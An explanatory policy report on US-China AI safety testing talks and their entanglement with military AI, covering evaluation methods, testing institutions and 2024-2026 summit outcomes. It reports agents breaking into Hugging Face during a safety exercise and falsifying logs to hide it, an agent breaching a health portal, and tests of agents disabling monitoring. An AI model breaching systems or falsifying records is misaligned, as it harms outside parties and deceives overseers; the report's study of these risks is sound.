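# Whether AI safety testing agreements can be separated from military AI competition

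## What a testing agreement is and what it would be separated from

A testing agreement is an understanding between states on how to test advanced AI models. In its lightest form, two governments tell each other what they test for and how. In its heaviest, each accepts a duty to test and has some way to check that the other did. The United States and China are discussing something close to the lightest form. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two countries' new Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Meanwhile, both countries are building AI into their armed forces, each with the other in mind. Whether the talks can go ahead separately while that continues depends a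 good deal on which of at least four meanings of "separate" is intended.

Testing agreements cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains one very large neural network on text, code and images, and the same network can then translate a letter, find a bug in a program or describe a satellite photograph. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek all run on general-purpose models like this. People increasingly use them as agents, giving the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and letting it work through the steps without prompting each one. Developers find out what a new model can do largely by trying it, because they do not build in its abilities one at a time.

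### How a safety test works

A safety test, or evaluation, is a structured trial of whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. The testers write a set of tasks, give the model the tools it needs, and score the outcome by a rule they set beforehand. Someone then has to interpret the score, usually by comparing it with a human expert's or an older model's.

To test cyberattack skill, the testers can build a cyber range, a closed network of practice computers. They leave some realistic weaknesses in it, hide a file on one machine and ask the model to fetch the file. They score the model on how far it gets and how often. Testers can run a biological test without a pathogen by asking two groups of novices to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that calls for skills similar to those needed for a biological attack. One group has the model's help and the other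 does not, and the difference between their results is a measure of how much the model would help an attacker.

Whether an AI agent evades human control depends on its tendencies as well as its skill. To test this, testers might give an agent an ordinary office job on a simulated company network, tell it that a program logs its actions, and set up the job so that it goes faster with the program off. They then check whether the agent switched the program off and whether it admitted doing so. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report of a real case, in which nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

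Testers often work with a more dangerous version of a model than the public gets. Developers frequently give the US government's testing office models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They do this because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping, and someone may find a way around the refusal.

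Testers also need the full record of an agent's steps, not just its final answer. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking can be correct even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way, which only the full record will show. This is awkward for an agreement between rivals, because the full record of a successful break-in is also a fairly good set of instructions for one.

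### Who does the testing

In the United States, a small office inside NIST does this testing. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. The Associated Press reported in November that it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, and that it has stopped publishing its research.

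The UK AI Security Institute does similar work on a larger scale. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times the American office's and its staff at more than three times the size. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio nearer eight to one. Neither the institute nor the American office can legally require a developer to act on its findings.

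China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which dates from February 2025. It is a network whose founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. China was not initially part of the international network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the association as a bid for a place in it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, call the association's arrival a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI but expect substantial domestic challenges.

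The standards committee TC260 is closer to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It maintains China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's annual updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence over AI without passing new binding rules.

### What the military competition consists of

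Each side wants to get AI into its armed forces sooner than the other, and to have it work better. War on the Rocks, an outlet on military strategy, lists the uses that make AI attractive: intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations, command and control, weapons that manoeuvre and find targets by themselves, and routine office work. Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese side comes from purchasing notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024.

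Intelligence analysis means sifting through more messages, images and news than people can read. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, extract key facts, compare images and analyse flight paths. Targeting support goes further and recommends what to strike. Command and control means directing many units at once. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at distances of over 200 miles.

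In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Safety testers also build cyber ranges. On autonomous weapons, The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes work on drone swarms that identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them independently.

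The American record is similar. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to papers Biddle (2026) obtained through a lawsuit and described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* explains that the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal serves more than three million staff, while its classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting. Later in 2026 the Pentagon opened classified systems to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several others. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* adds that Anthropic's Claude was already on classified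 systems, largely through Palantir's military platform, Maven.

Armies buy the same models as everyone else partly because nobody has better ones, and partly because the tasks are the same. McFaul and Bresnick note that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories and not the Chinese state develop China's most capable models. A program that summarises reports can be used for insurance claims or ship movements. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of a US congressional report, mentions a military notice asking for DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen to help write medical records. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on a sealed network without the developer's knowledge. Chinese military researchers use models from US companies too. Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense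 systems* (2026) reports that they have trained defence systems with the help of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The Chinese evidence is limited. A purchasing notice shows only what a unit wanted, and most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read had small budgets and deadlines of a few months. None was for a major weapons system. The congressional investigators did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Frontier models and military AI also overlap only partly, with the most overlap in intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. The software that lets a drone recognise a tank is usually a small specialised vision system, which a safety test for frontier models would not cover.

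### Four senses of "separate"

The easiest way to separate the two is to keep military AI off the agenda. The September 2026 summit roughly did this. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports an agreement on a channel for AI incidents and, as a separate item, a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. But talks can easily stray from an agenda. In November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

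Separating the content is a much stricter requirement, because the tests, and whatever the parties learn from running them, must reveal nothing of military value. Two health ministries could exclude all military staff and still fail to meet it if they exchanged a biology test with an answer key that a weapons programme could use. Conversely, content can be safe to share even when the agenda is military. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the case and explains that the early devices were simple enough to describe without compromising sensitive weapons information.

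An agreement has separate legal scope if its text exempts military systems. The exemption becomes ambiguous when the same model runs both a consumer chatbot and a planning tool on a classified network. It might cover the tool, the military's copy of the model, or the model altogether, and these make for very different agreements. Even an exemption without loopholes does not secure separate content, because testing the civilian version will show a rival a fair amount about what the military copy can do.

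An agreement is politically separate if it survives when the wider rivalry later gets worse. War on the Rocks reviews Cold War arrangements, only some of which lasted. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and Barack Obama used it again in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. European states and Russia exchanged information about their armed forces under the Vienna Document, but in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop. Both arrangements were entirely military, so a civilian agenda cannot explain the difference. It is more likely that a crisis makes a hotline more useful but makes information about one's own forces more dangerous to share.

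### Two views of whether it can be done

One view is that shared dangers make narrow deals possible between rivals who agree on little else. Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why states have cooperated on sensitive technology. Some risks are more than one state can manage alone. A state that leads in a technology may gain from giving away a safety technique, as with the permissive action links. Rivals may also want to know more about each other to avoid starting a conflict by mistake.

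In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest and the two compare notes, including on how to test for the ability to discover new pathogens or to evade a human operator. He does not expect binding, enforceable agreements or ask the two countries to trust each other. Each side would gain technique and a sense of whether the other understands the problem, because a long technical conversation tends to show whether officials who claim to take a risk seriously have thought about it.

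The opposing view is that no work on a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military purposes, is militarily neutral. The argument starts from the purchasing records. If the PLA runs on commercial models, it benefits from advances in China's civilian AI sector, as McFaul and Bresnick conclude. They are arguing for limits on chip exports and do not discuss testing, but their reasoning is easy to extend to it. A better test helps a developer find and fix a model's weaknesses, which makes the model more reliable for the army that downloads it. The link is more direct for cyber skills, because a developer can also use a good measure of attack ability as a training target. The think tank CNAS (2026) judges that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Trump gave the political version of the argument after the September summit: "When you're leading,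 you don't open it up to each other."

The testers are not neutral either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate that includes assessing adversaries' AI systems, developing test methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and ensuring US dominance of international standards. A Chinese delegation meeting with CAISSI would be dealing with an office whose duties include studying China's models for weaknesses.

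The evidence that frontier models are dual-use is strong, and nobody on the cooperative side seriously disputes it, but it does not follow that every test is equally dual-use. The main question is how much a particular exchange adds to safety compared with what it adds to a rival's capability. Sheehan accepts that the line between testing for an ability and building it can be thin, and offers a rule of thumb that a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is probably one to want even an adversary to adopt. The figures are invented, and a real weakness of the proposal is that nobody can reliably measure either quantity. The historical comparison with permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, is also weaker than it looks. Explaining the lock does not improve the bomb, whereas sharing a test of attack skill could help a rival build that skill.

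Bucknall and colleagues, who are sympathetic to cooperation, take a middle position. They judge evaluations harder for rivals to share than protocols or research on verification (ways of checking compliance without taking the other side's word), but do not think governments should avoid evaluations for that reason. Probasco and colleagues, who document the military use of AI, warn that looser export controls would help the PLA. They also urge Washington to pursue talks with China on the responsible use of military decision-support systems, which would put military AI on the agenda. They think binding commitments are unlikely, but hope that continued discussion could produce minimum technical standards.

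## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The two governments have put very little about AI in writing. The AI part of their September 2026 summit, the most substantial result so far, takes up about three sentences in each side's version. Most of the rest comes from remarks to reporters and from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes of its own meetings. A point that appears in both governments' readouts is more reliable than one that appears in only one.

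### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. On the eve of the meeting, Capelouto (2024) reported in *US and China’s AI talks likely won’t result in any deals* that American officials had ruled out a joint statement or any concrete result.

It is less clear whether the talks concerned military AI. Capelouto reports that, according to the White House, the talks would probably not cover AI in nuclear arsenals, election interference, or specific complaints about Chinese hacking. A heading in the same article calls military use a key focus for both countries, but the text under it does not describe the agenda. It describes what the two countries were building, including a fighter jet that AI had flown in a US Air Force exercise. A Vietnamese newspaper report from later that year, Báo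 Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, adds that the Geneva talks apparently did not cover decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons were therefore very probably not discussed. Other military uses of AI may have come up, because Washington wanted to express a general worry that China's AI could undermine American national security, which is hard to do without mentioning the People's Liberation Army. If they did, Washington raised them as a grievance, and neither side expected the meeting to end in an agreement.

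Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. According to Báo Gia Lai, the White House published this wording and the Chinese government's summary repeated it. No later statement on military AI has had the same backing from both sides.

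The statement is still narrow. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, which leaves room for AI in the warning systems and staff work that inform the decision. It also came from the leaders' meeting, not from the AI talks. The two countries began with nuclear weapons, where a one-sentence principle required little of either, instead of starting with harmless civilian matters and working up to weapons, as some might expect of rivals.

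### The two-year gap and the Beijing summit

Official AI talks then lapsed. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. It would take place more than two years after the Geneva talks.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described the result differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment, but does not mention AI. Beijing confirmed within days that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that a shared worry behind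 the dialogue was the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs.

The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the leaders discussed the idea of a dialogue in May but did not formalise it. This could reconcile the two accounts, since China seems to have announced something that Washington still regarded as under discussion.

The Board of Trade shows what the two governments can do when both want a result. They gave it a name and a defined job, managing trade in "non-sensitive goods". Restricting the board to those goods does for trade roughly what a military exclusion would have to do for AI testing. By September the board was operating and had agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

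### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, which gave the United States and China a concrete problem to discuss. Until then, the danger they shared had been people misusing AI. This time, as far as the reports show, no one had wanted the agents to attack an outside platform. VOA reported that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so the problem also involved more than one country.

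If the agents had entered a Chinese hospital network instead, the defenders would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders running on American models and covering their tracks, and would have had good reason to suspect a state attack. The falsified logs would have made it harder for American officials to show that it was an accident, because logs are the evidence they would have needed. In an early call, they could at least have told the Chinese side that Washington knew about the agents and was trying to stop them.

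Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a similar case to The Straits Times. He argued that the two countries do not need to trust each other before setting up an alert mechanism, because it rests on a vulnerability they share. He also said it would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

The channel is closely connected to Hugging Face, although officials have not linked the two by name in their reported remarks. Before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), an Arabic-language report. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger for an alert would be an agent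 gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

The break-in also happened during a safety exercise, so it connects the incident channel to testing more directly than the diplomats' texts do. Testing a dangerous ability can itself cause an accident that one government then has to explain to another. How to contain an agent during a test is therefore a practical subject for an exchange of testing methods.

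### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before the presidents' talks. It was mainly a trade meeting, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carries the official Chinese report from the state news agency Xinhua. The report is mostly about economic matters and covers AI only in its closing sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

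Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue was now in place and that its next meeting might be in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how the system would work.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI. He proposed that they continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and said AI must stay under human control. The readout does not connect human control with weapons or armed forces.

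Each government then published a list of results. The White House's list, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), records the founding of the Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue, to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. It also includes promises of another exchange "by November 2026" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list appears in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on the English-language news site of the Chinese armed forces. Item seven of the eight contains almost the same three sentences as the White House's version.

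The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps "AI" throughout. The Chinese text also schedules the next exchange "in" November, while the American text has "by" November. The AI passages in both texts omit the national security threshold that Bessent mentioned in New York, which leaves "incidents" undefined. Testing does not appear in either passage.

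China's list covers the armed forces in a separate, unnumbered paragraph after item eight, under which the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This makes the memorandum formally a military matter, unlike the AI channel, though neither was ready to sign.

The channel was also far from usable. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Arab48 noted that the White House had not named the agencies that would run it. Triolo lists two steps that have to come first. Each government needs a domestic rule requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn a rival about an accident it has not heard of. The two governments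 then need a common threshold for passing reports on to each other.

Specialists disagree on where that threshold should be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold, unauthorised access, is much lower. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's standard, but Chan's only if the damage were severe. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly. Such an incident would be a military emergency regardless of which channel carried the first message.

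A call on an emergency line may go unanswered. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told the newspaper that an alert mechanism was readily achievable as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. He doubted that the two countries would use it effectively and noted that the companies had no part in it.

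Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Trump's comments support this view. According to CBS News, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent made the first public mention of testing seven weeks later, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and that he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

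The speech is good evidence of what the American side intended, because Bessent leads the administration's dealings with China and was reading from prepared remarks. But he said "expect", not "agreed", and the Chinese statements from September and November cover only risks, benefits, misuse and human control. A Chinese official could discuss those subjects at length without describing a test.

The phrase "before their release" also limits what Bessent's proposal covers. An army that adapts a model for a classified network does not release it in the ordinary sense, so the proposal, taken literally, would cover the civilian product before launch but not the versions that armed forces later make from it. It is unclear whether he meant to exclude those versions, and neither government has proposed a text that would settle the question.

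### Shenzhen and the two accounts of human control

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after Washington tightened its rules on China's access to AI chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI and called it one of the trip's main achievements.

Bessent's wording varied within the interview. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and added in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He later put it as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

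These are very different commitments. The broad version would cover a drone that picks its own target mid-battle. The last version covers only the launch of a major operation, so a general who orders an offensive would satisfy it even if software chose every target afterward. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

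The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, follows Xinhua in reporting Xi's view that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi had used nearly the same phrase in September. The report presents human control as something the two countries should ensure, not something they had just agreed on.

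Both accounts could be accurate. "Always" and "human control" are broad enough to cover military use, and Bessent may have spelled out what he took the general phrase to mean. Alternatively, the presidents may have discussed military decisions and Beijing chose not to publicise it. The 2024 statement counts somewhat against this explanation, because the Chinese government published a line about human control of nuclear weapons that time. Its silence in 2026 suggests that it did not think it had made a new military commitment, or did not want to be held to one. Until the two governments publish a common text, the evidence for a military understanding is an American official's television interview.

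The other results of the trip do not fill the gap. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That is a change of tone from September, when he was reluctant to add any, but he did not specify one. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, according to Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), a Greek report with the full text, although it would have been a natural place to repeat the 2024 principle on AI and nuclear weapons.

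### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue held its November round. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and specialists who spoke to VOA expected a round during or around the APEC summit. The reports from Shenzhen describe what the presidents said about AI but do not mention a separate session of officials, and neither government appears to have published a result.

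It is unclear whether the round took place, partly because the September texts promised an "exchange" without specifying who would take part. The Korea Times took this to mean the Trump-Xi meeting itself, in which case the round took place when the presidents discussed AI on 19 November. If it meant a working session where technical staff compare how they test models, there is no public sign of one. Only such a session would do what Bessent described in his speech, since two presidents are unlikely to compare testing methods themselves.

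Expectations for the summit were low in any case. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA beforehand that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

Trump and Xi plan to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was cutting back the G20's own agenda and treating the summit as a setting for the two presidents. Neither government seems to have announced an AI item for the meeting. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), and that plan may offer an opening for AI. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military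 AI* noted that Bessent's interview did not make clear whether the presidents had set a schedule for further talks on military AI.

### The record in early December 2026

| Occasion | AI in general | Military AI | Who stands behind the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Exchange of views on risk | Nuclear weapons very probably off the agenda | No joint statement |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Nothing reported | Human control of nuclear use; prudence with military AI | Both governments |
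| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Plan for a dialogue on AI governance | Nothing reported | China only |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | US proposal for incident alerts | Nothing reported | Bessent; China confirms only that AI came up |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | SI Dialogue and incident channel | Separate memorandum on military crisis communication, not specific to AI | Both governments |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Expected exchange of testing practices | Human judgment "in command", without mention of armed forces | United States only |
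| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | AI to stay under human control | Humans involved in major military decisions | China for the general phrase; Bessent for the military one |

Incidents, testing and human control of military decisions have all advanced through the same series of presidential meetings, with Treasury Secretary Bessent speaking for the American side on each. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead official on relations with China, and he worked with He Lifeng to create the AI dialogue. Bessent, a treasury secretary with a trade portfolio, also announced the understanding on military AI, while the two militaries are negotiating a memorandum that, as far as is publicly known, does not mention AI.

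This arrangement has probably helped testing get onto the agenda, since governments want a presidential summit to produce results and an exchange of practices is easy to agree on. It also leaves a gap between the two lines of communication. If an AI agent broke into a military network, officials would have to decide during the emergency whether it was an AI incident or a military crisis, and the published texts contain no rule for deciding.

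None of the published texts provides for verification. This hardly matters for the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described, because a government can try a method on its own models and see whether it works. The lack of verification matters more for a promise to keep humans in military decisions, because those decisions take place inside command posts and classified software that the other side cannot see.

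## What governments and laboratories want from testing talks

The American and Chinese governments would give up little by comparing notes on how to test AI models, so each can support it for its own reasons. American officials mostly want to keep dangerous models away from criminals and avoid surprises from China. Chinese officials and scholars want a say in the rules, and they fear that Washington would use the results against Chinese companies. The companies building the models worry about less careful rivals, and several also sell to the armed forces.

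### Washington

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the talks were "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. By November he also wanted the two countries to compare their tests and avoid misreading each other.

Even the country that is ahead has reason to want transparency about testing. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is about to release an open-weight model that can find flaws in hospital software. Nobody can take the model back once people have downloaded it, so American officials would want to know beforehand whether the laboratory tests for that ability and what score would lead it to withhold the model. They would have to explain American practice in return, but a general explanation would reveal little.

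Bessent has also described AI as a race that the United States must win. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told an audience in Washington on 8 September, adding that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", including the large American defence budget. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was aiming at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so the remarks are poor evidence of a negotiating position. But they do match official policy. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the White House plan of July 2025 as placing the country "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

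The two messages are compatible as long as testing does not delay anything. Exchanging testing methods would not cause delays, but a bad test result can be a reason to hold a model back for months. A government that thinks nothing matters more than its lead will be reluctant to accept such delays under an agreement with the country it is racing.

Trump is more guarded than Bessent. According to CBS News, he told reporters after the September summit that he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", and put the lead at one to two years. He also said that China wanted to stop American progress. He did not specify what he did not want to integrate. If he meant the models, the two governments could still discuss how to test them, but if he meant technical knowledge in general, he ruled out most of what Bessent described six weeks later. The first reading is more likely, because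 a treasury secretary is unlikely to use a prepared speech to promise something the president had just refused.

Even an exchange of methods would force American officials to decide how much of their own procedure to reveal. In September 2026 a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that supports his June executive order. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access to the models. Security agencies may also take part in the testing. Under the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, evaluators from across the government can participate through an interagency task force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A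 description detailed enough to help Beijing might therefore include information that the US government has not yet made public.

### Beijing

Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of his keynote speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to AI safety. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always stay under human control. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. According to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Bloomberg column in The Korea Times, the central tension in China's position is that it supports safety as a common aim but objects to it as a reason for restricting China.

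Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster, warned more bluntly that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The fear has some basis, since Washington has already cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls. If a shared test found that a Chinese model was good at cyberattacks, American officials could cite the score as grounds for banning the model or tightening the rules on chips.

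China has made similar use of a security finding. Xiao reports that the country's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba told its staff to stop using the model. The American company lost a customer as a result, whether or not the finding was sound. Negotiators on both sides would have to expect safety test results to reach trade officials.

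In May, Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's centre for AI governance, set out the terms she thought China could accept. Her first condition is reciprocity. She argues that China should exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming techniques (ways of attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but should not let itself be "folded passively into" assessments that the United States defines alone. This would allow each side to bring and explain its own tests, but would rule out an arrangement in which the American testing office writes the tests and applies them to Chinese models.

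Cai also wants a limited scope, so that "AI security" does not become a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. Her list of suitable subjects still includes a military one, limits on AI in nuclear command, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. Her third condition, that governance must stay open to developing countries, fits awkwardly with a deal between two powers.

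Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes the most detailed Chinese case for a narrow exchange. In May she called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and exercises in which the two sides work through the same imagined accident. By September she had sorted the subjects into three groups: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of AI systems, and wider effects on society such as unemployment. Testing falls mainly under malfunctions. She suggests that a joint technical working group meet regularly to compare evaluation methods and what each country expects of developers before release.

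Her practical proposals include that researchers should be able to meet online or in third countries without worrying that attending will hurt their next visa application, and that governments should avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. Washington tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting, which is close to what she had advised against.

Xiao also criticises her own government. She writes that Beijing asks for technical engagement instead of politics, but has not publicly set an agenda or specific objectives for the talks and has let the United States propose most of the topics. Neither she nor Cai speaks for the government, so their views are better evidence of what respectable Chinese experts can argue in public than of what Chinese diplomats will offer. Still, their arguments fit Xi's speech well, and both name the exchange of evaluation methods as something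 China could do.

### What Framework 3.0 does not require

The standards committee TC260 lists the dangers that worry American testers in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, the latest version: models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The committee also asks developers to validate safety during training. But the framework is guidance, as the China technology analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express, and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to follow a model's training.

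China's binding rules apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Such a company may have to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch, and afterwards it must control content and label what the AI produced. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms. These powers are in some ways greater than those of the American testing office, but they cover only public services. According to Zhao, releasing a model's weights may not count as offering one. By the same logic, a model that only an army uses would fall outside the rules.

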